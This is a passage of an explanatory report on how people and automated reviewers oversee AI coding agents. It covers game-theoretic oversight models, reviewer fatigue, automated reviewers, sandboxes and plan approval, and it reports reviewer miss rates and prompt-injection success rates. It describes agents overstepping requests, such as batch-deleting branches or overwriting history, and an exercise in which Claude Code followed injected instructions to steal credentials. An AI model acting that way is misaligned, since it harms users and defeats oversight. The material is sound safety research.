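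The first prompt looks worthwhile by itself but leaves the user slightly worse off, by 0.005. This change equals the Δ of a prompt to a tired tester, because if the agent drops any one of 51 similar prompts, the later ones all move up a place and the user loses only the last and least careful answer.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to many rounds and adds a penalty for using the human's attention. At each step, a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to play (act) or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

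In the main version, both players receive the same reward. Both get a large penalty if an unsafe action runs, a small one whenever the agent asks and another small one whenever the human oversees. The table shows one step with the penalties from the paper's first experiment (50, 0.1 and 0.1), assuming that oversight always replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

| Agent and human | Proposed action is safe | Proposed action is unsafe |
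|---|---|---|
| Play, trust | 0 | −50 |
| Play, oversee | −0.1 | −50.1 |
| Ask, trust | −0.1 | −50.1 |
| Ask, oversee | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The best combination is for the agent to play and the human to trust when an action is safe, and for the agent to ask and the human to oversee when it is unsafe. But play and trust is also stable when the action is unsafe. If the human trusts, the agent only adds 0.1 to the loss by asking, and if the agent plays, the human only adds 0.1 by overseeing. An agent that has stopped asking and a user who has stopped reading can get stuck there, because neither can reduce the loss alone.

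The first theorem shows that, under two assumptions, an agent's switch from asking to acting in one situation can't harm the human if it benefits the agent. The first assumption is that the game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The human's expected reward is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the agent does. The second assumption, the ask-burden condition, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent asks less, which rules out a private benefit from being asked. When the agent gains from the switch, the potential rises by the same amount, and the human's expected reward rises by that amount plus any increase in the remainder.

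If the rewards are identical, there is no remainder, so the condition holds. It could fail for a bank that needs signed approvals to show its auditors, if the agent places no value on the signatures. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee safety. If the user approves everything, an agent that stops asking spares both of them the penalty for asking, but the harmful actions still run.

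The second theorem assumes identical rewards and at least one pair of policies under which no unsafe action ever runs. Among such pairs, one has the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing, and neither player can reduce that penalty alone without letting unsafe actions through. The theorem proves that this good arrangement exists but not that the players will find it, because independent learning in such games is only guaranteed to reach some stable arrangement, which could be mutual neglect.

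In the experiments, the players did find it. In the first experiment, the researchers trained a policy to reach a goal along dirt paths on a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava across the paths in three places. The simulated human could recognise a dangerous move but didn't know the way to the goal, so when it oversaw a step, it chose a safe move at random. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps in which the players intervened fell from about half to 28.2%.

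The researchers also tried unequal charges of 0.05 for the agent to ask and 0.5 for the human to oversee. Violations again fell to zero, with the agent asking in about 40% of steps and the human overseeing in about 32%. The theory gives only a weak guarantee here. It limits the human's loss from a self-interested switch to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private charge per step and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, four times the penalty for stepping in lava.

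The second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, a party host asks the assistant to give everyone on an email invitation access through a smart lock. The guest list is ambiguous and the request gives no end time, so acting without asking has an 80% chance of one violation and a 75% chance of another, each with a penalty of 40. Asking and overseeing each carry a charge of 3. On average, never asking is worth −32 and always asking about −18. The paper reports about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but this leaves out some of the charges and the 30% chance that the task stops early. Including them, as the figure for always asking does, lowers the value to about +11, which is still clearly the best.

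Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to play the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

Real users are unlikely to be so selective. The "human" was instructed to oversee risky or unclear actions, and practised on many tasks with a penalty for each violation. Acting without asking at a risky step usually had a 70% to 95% chance of causing a violation, so mistakes soon became apparent. A user who meets one harmful action in 1,000 gets almost no such feedback. Oversight in the game also always worked, whereas real users can read a prompt and miss the danger. Finally, the game doesn't model fatigue. The penalty for oversight stays the same throughout, and the hundredth prompt is no harder to judge than the first.

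### When a prompt is a warning

Rarer prompts could help even a user who never tires, because each prompt carries more information. In Tong's extension of the Oversight Game, the chief executive approves the change with the hidden bug because she infers nothing from being asked. If she knew that the agent asks only when it has found a bug, the prompt would raise her estimate of the probability of a bug from 30% to 100%. The change's expected value would fall from +49 to −840, and she would refuse.

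If she ignores this signal, she refuses only when she already puts the chance of a bug above 430/1,270, or about 34%. The agent expects her to approve, so it doesn't ask, which avoids the charge of 100 in this example, and the bug goes through. Tong calls the range of cases where this happens a "slab" of avoidable harm.

With informative prompts, asking becomes worthwhile even though the agent isn't sure that she minds the bug. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds, asking only about buggy changes improves the average result by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Asking is worthwhile as long as that chance exceeds 100/840, about 12%, however rare bugs are. An agent that could withdraw the change might do better still, but in this model it can only act or ask.

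Tong suggests removing the slab by making prompts either a credible signal or scarce enough to be informative. An agent that asks about everything can't do either of these.

A human who ignores the signal at first can still learn over repeated rounds. Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that wants to pull an item from a damaged shelf. In 90% of such attempts, the operator sees an accident that a sound shelf would never cause, so she learns quickly, but only after an accident. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though it expects her to approve this time, so that she becomes suspicious by the next round. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that she minds exceeds the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two ways of learning.

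A prompt works as a signal only if the user knows the agent's rule for asking. Someone used to a coding agent that asks about every test run would first have to learn that a new agent's prompts mean something else.

### A reviewer who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model fatigue in a human expert who shares image classification with an AI system. Each image the system passes on adds one to the expert's workload. The expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve, in one example from a peak of 95% towards 50%. The system uses both the image and the workload to learn which images to pass on within a set budget. It was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant.

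The expert is simulated and recovers only between sessions. When tired, it picks a wrong label at random, while a tired user of a coding agent mostly approves what the agent asks to do.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to agents' actions. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score and escalates it to a human reviewer if the score is high enough. The reviewer judges the ℓ-th escalated action correctly with probability

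r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 prompts, then loses 2 percentage points with each further prompt, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation runs through 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand and chose mostly because they were hard to judge. It counts 83 as dangerous: 31 that the guard should block and 52 that only need approval.

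| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard escalates everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the result is a consequence of the model. The curve's starting point is also generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh.

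Fewer prompts reduce harm in this model only because the guard tends to leave out the safer actions. Suppose instead that the guard picks 64% of actions to escalate at random, and that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence. By the formula, the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from about 52% with full escalation to about 59%. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions, so each extra prompt adds to the total caught.

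Even if a perfect guard escalated exactly the 83 dangerous actions in this test set, the tiring reviewer would still let about 37% through, because 83 is far more than the reviewer can handle. Harm is rare in ordinary coding, so a perfect guard would seldom exceed the reviewer's capacity there.

Evidence from clinicians raises doubts about using a running count of prompts to represent fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received more than a million reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also became 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. But the number of visits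 a clinician handled made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time.

The study is observational, and accepting a reminder isn't always right. Still, it suggests that avoiding bursts and repeated prompts might help an agent more than counting a user's prompts over the day.

### Saving prompts for risky actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Ten are harmful and lose 500 each, and the other 9,990 gain 1 each. The agent asks for approval only when it considers an action risky, and it flags 9 of the harmful actions and 200 of the harmless ones.

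The share of harmful actions among the prompts rises from 0.1% to 4.3%, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23. If a gain of 1 is a minute saved, perfect reading used to prevent an average loss of 30 seconds per prompt, compared with approving everything unread. It now prevents an average loss of more than 21 minutes per prompt. The user has a much better reason to read, and harmful actions are no longer so rare that people tend to overlook them.

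The next table compares five policies. The average tester again has a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-veto rate of 3%. The attentive user has a catch rate of 60% and a false-veto rate of 6%, the same as Yan's participants. The totals leave out the time that prompts take.

| Policy | Prompts | Harmful actions that run | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 10 | 4,990 |
| Ask an average tester about everything | 10,000 | 8.6 | 5,370 |
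| Ask an average tester about flagged actions | 209 | 8.8 | 5,596 |
| Ask an attentive user about flagged actions | 209 | 4.6 | 7,678 |
| Drop all flagged actions | 0 | 1 | 9,290 |

If the user reads prompts no more carefully than before, prompting only for risky actions lets slightly more harmful actions run. Total value still rises a little because the user refuses fewer good actions, and the user is interrupted 9,791 fewer times. The improvement is large only if the user starts reading the prompts attentively.

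Dropping the flagged actions is better than both ways of asking about them, because a harmless flagged action is worth only 1 here and even the attentive user approves 40% of the harmful ones. Asking the attentive user becomes better than dropping once a harmless flagged action is worth about 10. That value is plausible for many risky steps, such as deploying the program the user asked the agent to build.

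There is little direct evidence that showing users fewer prompts makes them more attentive. Yan's participants did no better when a model approved some of the safe actions for them. But overreaching actions were common in that experiment even without the model, so it can't show what happens when prompts for harmful actions go from very rare to occasional.

Results from hospitals are more encouraging. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and that 84% of these overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. The same review describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which doctors received only the highly relevant alerts and then gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska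 and colleagues, 2019) sets out a randomised design for such a trial, in which intensive care units switch to the tailored alerts at different times.

Sorting alerts by severity may help too. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system sorted them and 34% where it didn't. The 100% rate might mean that clinicians couldn't override those alerts.

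Economic theory offers a better argument for leaving distracting details out of a prompt than for skipping the prompt altogether. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models a teacher who cares only about the student's decisions and may withhold some material so that the student concentrates on what matters most. Withholding can help only if there are more than two possible states of the world, so when the only question is whether an action is harmful or fine, a user who rationally decides how much attention to pay gains nothing from being told less.

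Every way of rationing prompts depends on the agent, or a separate guard, recognising risky actions. A hospital can list dangerous drug pairs in advance, but the danger of a shell command often depends on what the files contain and who else uses them. On Turan's hard cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all the safe ones. The safety labels were also uncertain. When a language model judged the 125 actions in three roles, it called 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one.

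The share of harmful actions the agent must flag depends on how much better the user gets at catching them when there are fewer prompts. Asking an average tester about every action catches 13.6% of harmful actions. If fewer prompts only restore the 17% catch rate of a fresh tester, the agent has to flag at least 80% of harmful actions to do as well. If they raise the catch rate to 60%, flagging 23% is enough.

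The user's knowledge may be most needed for the harmful actions that the agent fails to flag. An agent that wrongly believes nobody uses the old branches will rate their deletion as routine and run it without a prompt. If it had asked about everything, the user would have had at least a small chance of stopping the deletion.

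## What works better than approving every action?

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most of the permission prompts that users of their coding agents used to answer themselves. This automated reviewer is one of five alternatives to approving every action, and each leaves different decisions to the user.

| Alternative | What the user still decides | What researchers have measured |
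|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | Actions the reviewer hands back, and any the user has reserved | Catch rates, false-veto rates and harm in real sessions |
| Sandbox | What the agent may reach, and any exceptions | Number of prompts |
| Approval of a whole plan | Whether the plan is what they want | How often users reject plans |
| Confirmation at chosen checkpoints | Whether the work so far is right | Time taken and users' preferences |
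| Prompts that state consequences | Every action that needs approval | Catch rates and false-veto rates |

No study appears to have compared all five approaches by how much harm each lets through, and the last column shows why ranking them would be hard. A tool can also use several at once.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode runs file reads, searches, most edits inside the project and commands covered by a narrow user-written rule without review. It suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review. Most other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer, which Anthropic says works in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence and makes the decision.

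The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A separate check scans that content and warns the agent. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands was worse at judging actions that went beyond the request. A reviewer that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

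By default, the reviewer blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that predate the session, and sending sensitive data outside the project. A user's request permits only what it names. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, so auto mode would have blocked the command in the branches example. Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the ban. The message can be lost in a long session, so Anthropic advises writing a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

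When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Approving the action in that prompt turns auto mode back on.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, as a research preview for one type of subscription. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set a different default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Users and organisations can still choose another mode, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy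 law start in Manual mode.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

According to its March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
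| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false vetoes but lets more harm through. The 17% rests on so few cases that sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include oversteps that nobody noticed. The reviewer may do better or worse on those.

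Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 loses 500 and the others gain 1. Asking a reviewer with a catch rate of 83% and a false-veto rate of 0.4% improves the average result per action by 0.41. The improvement is 0.04 with the average tester in Anthropic's experiment and 0.5 with a rational overseer. Even if the reviewer missed twice as many harmful actions, the improvement would be 0.33.

The March post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. By August, Anthropic was reporting that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested, including the experiment in which the reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands. The two statements are compatible because the later one compares auto mode with how people actually review.

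### Harm in real sessions

The August post also compares harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm the user hadn't explicitly requested reached a severity of 7 or more out of 10 in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. That level includes deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

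These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions could well attract more flags, because the agent does more in them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. But an agent that does more also has more chances to cause harm, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode even more.

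Users also chose their own mode at the time. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who follows this advice puts the most dangerous work into the manual group. That group may also include commands that no person reviewed, because standing rules for Python or the whole shell apply in Manual mode. If it does, the comparison still fairly represents Manual mode as people use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a person's judgement.

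A model did the grading, but Anthropic doesn't say which one or how often it agreed with people. If the grader resembles the reviewer, it may miss the same harms, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader also had to judge whether the user had asked for the action, which is the judgement the reviewer most often gets wrong.

Finally, Anthropic has the same stake in this comparison as in its experiment with testers, and it gave neither the number of sessions nor a margin of error. The result agrees with the controlled experiment, which had a much cleaner design, so auto mode probably lets less harm through than typical manual approval, though the size of the difference is much less certain. The August change offers a better test, because Enterprise accounts kept Manual mode as their default for a while after the other plans switched. Comparing how harm changed in the two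 groups would remove much of the effect of users' own choices.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's version, described in *Auto-review*, keeps the agent in a sandbox with the same limits on files and network access. The only change is who answers when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. The reviewer never examines actions that the sandbox already allows.

OpenAI's reviewer also has access to more information than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. If an agent proposes to cancel a job on a shared computer, OpenAI's reviewer can check whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up, which Anthropic's reviewer often can't do. The drawback is that OpenAI's reviewer reads text that the agent or an attacker may have influenced.

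After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's staff, the agent found a safer approach after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Because users approve most requests anyway, this measures how rarely the reviewer gets in the way more than how accurate it is. To test safety, they used artificial cases, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of those in which the agent overstepped. This result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real sessions.

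The only direct comparison of Auto-review and auto mode is a test of hidden malicious instructions that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic reports a success rate of only 0.09% for its latest models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the version tested.

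### Limiting what a mistake can do

A sandbox limits harm without requiring a person to judge each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code, in which the agent can read files and write inside its workspace but has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

In off-switch game terms, a reviewer changes the probability that a harmful action runs, while a sandbox changes U. If a sandbox reduces the loss from a harmful action from 500 to 5, the most that reading a prompt can save falls from 0.5 to 0.005 per action. If a routine action saves a minute, that is 0.3 seconds, which is too little to justify reading the prompt.

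This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention or expertise. Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine partly because Cowork's typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command. The virtual machine is a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.

The 84% measures convenience, though, and there seems to be no published figure for how much harm the sandbox prevents. An agent can still ruin the files inside its workspace. Much useful work also requires actions outside the sandbox, such as publishing code or sending a message, and somebody has to judge those actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

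### Plans and checkpoints

Claude Code's plan mode moves the user's decision to the start of a task. The agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can then hand the individual steps to auto mode, approve each edit by hand, or send the plan back. If the user chooses auto mode, they judge the goal and auto mode's reviewer checks the commands, so each does the part it is better suited to.

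Users reject 39% of plans, so many users are clearly reading them critically. But nobody seems to have planted harmful steps in plans to see how many users would catch. A step can also go wrong even when the plan looks fine. For example, "Delete branches that are no longer in use" sounds sensible, but the agent may choose the wrong branches when it carries out the step.

*When Should Users Check?* calculates when a user should check an agent's work during a task. In its model, the agent carries out a series of steps, each with some chance of error, and one error spoils everything after it. At each checkpoint, the user looks at the result and, if it is wrong, goes back through the steps to find and correct the first mistake. The agent then redoes the steps that followed. Checking more often takes more of the user's time but makes errors quicker to find and repair. An algorithm works backwards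 from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. Even a fairly reliable agent can be worth checking midway, because one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten in a row without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

*When Should Users Check?* tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the chosen checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The study didn't compare them with approving every step, so it doesn't show how much they improve on permission prompts.

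The model also assumes that users recognise errors when they look. In the researchers' own preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. More importantly, the model assumes that the agent can redo any action that goes wrong. That is reasonable for a badly cropped photo but not for a deleted database, where a check is useful only before the action.

### Prompts that state consequences

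The remaining alternative is to leave the decision with the user and give them better evidence for it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people stopped more harmful requests when the prompt stated the consequence, mostly because it gave them more facts. After adjustment, stating the consequence instead of listing the same facts in order reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

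To write these prompts, software has to track where the contents of each file came from and compare the proposed action with the user's original restriction. Hossain and colleagues tested that software on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. If it had blocked every action it considered a violation or couldn't assess, it would have stopped 94% of the harmful actions and 6% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, people who saw the best prompt stopped 76% of the harmful actions and 14% of the harmless ones. The two tests used different cases, but they suggest that software able to write a good warning may often do better by blocking the action itself than by asking a person.

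That result depends on the user having stated the restriction and on a complete record of the agent's actions. The software flagged 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when the record was complete, but 64% when it had gaps. The researchers suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending uncertain cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing.

### What a reviewer can't know

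An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it also doesn't know U, which is what makes the overseer in the off-switch game useful. If the reviewer knew exactly what the agent knows and approved every action with a positive expected value, asking it would be worth max(E[U], 0), the same as deciding alone, so Δ would be 0. A reviewer helps in practice because real agents, unlike the ideal agent in the game, get carried away by a task, misread a situation or follow planted instructions, and a second model with a narrower job can catch these mistakes.

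In the branches example, the reviewer sees the same words from users who want the shared copies deleted and from users whose colleagues would lose work. The best it can do is approve, for an average result of 4, whereas asking an attentive user is worth 9. A more intelligent reviewer couldn't close that gap of 5, because only the user knows the missing fact.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user said had authorised it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

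Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this weakness because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and almost any user would have wanted to stop them. It shows that a model catches such commands more reliably than a distracted person does, but it provides little evidence about commands that are right for one user and disastrous for another.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that some ambiguities are irreducible because no model can supply context that the user never gave. It also notes that none of the 21 products it surveyed relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The survey argument has lost force since April 2026, as model reviewers have become a normal part of coding agents, but the argument about missing context doesn't depend on what companies deploy.

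A reviewer that relies on the user's words can also fail when those words don't express the user's wishes. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included stealing credentials, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent can reach would have prevented this, because the request came from the user and a reviewer would have had no reason to object.

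That leaves the person mainly with decisions that depend on private knowledge or on how much risk to accept. These include what the task is for, whether anybody still needs the data that the agent is about to delete, and what the agent may say in the user's name. The customers Vorwerck interviewed divide the work in similar ways. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review before it goes out to colleagues. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies every action by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their practices illustrate a sensible division of work but don't show how common it is.

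Users can write rules that force a prompt for such decisions, and auto mode follows these rules. But users then have to foresee what will matter, and the rules that Yan's participants wrote protected them less well than judging each action did. The agent could instead ask when it is unsure what the user wants, but Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This reduces interruptions, but a reviewer can't answer for the user when the question is what the user meant.

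The user also decides what happens after repeated blocks. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, then at the reviewer's measured error rates about 1 in 6 blocked actions would be harmful, so a prompt about a blocked action deserves far more attention than an ordinary prompt. A user who has stopped reading prompts could still approve a harmful action that the reviewer had blocked. Neither company appears to have published how often users approve blocked actions.
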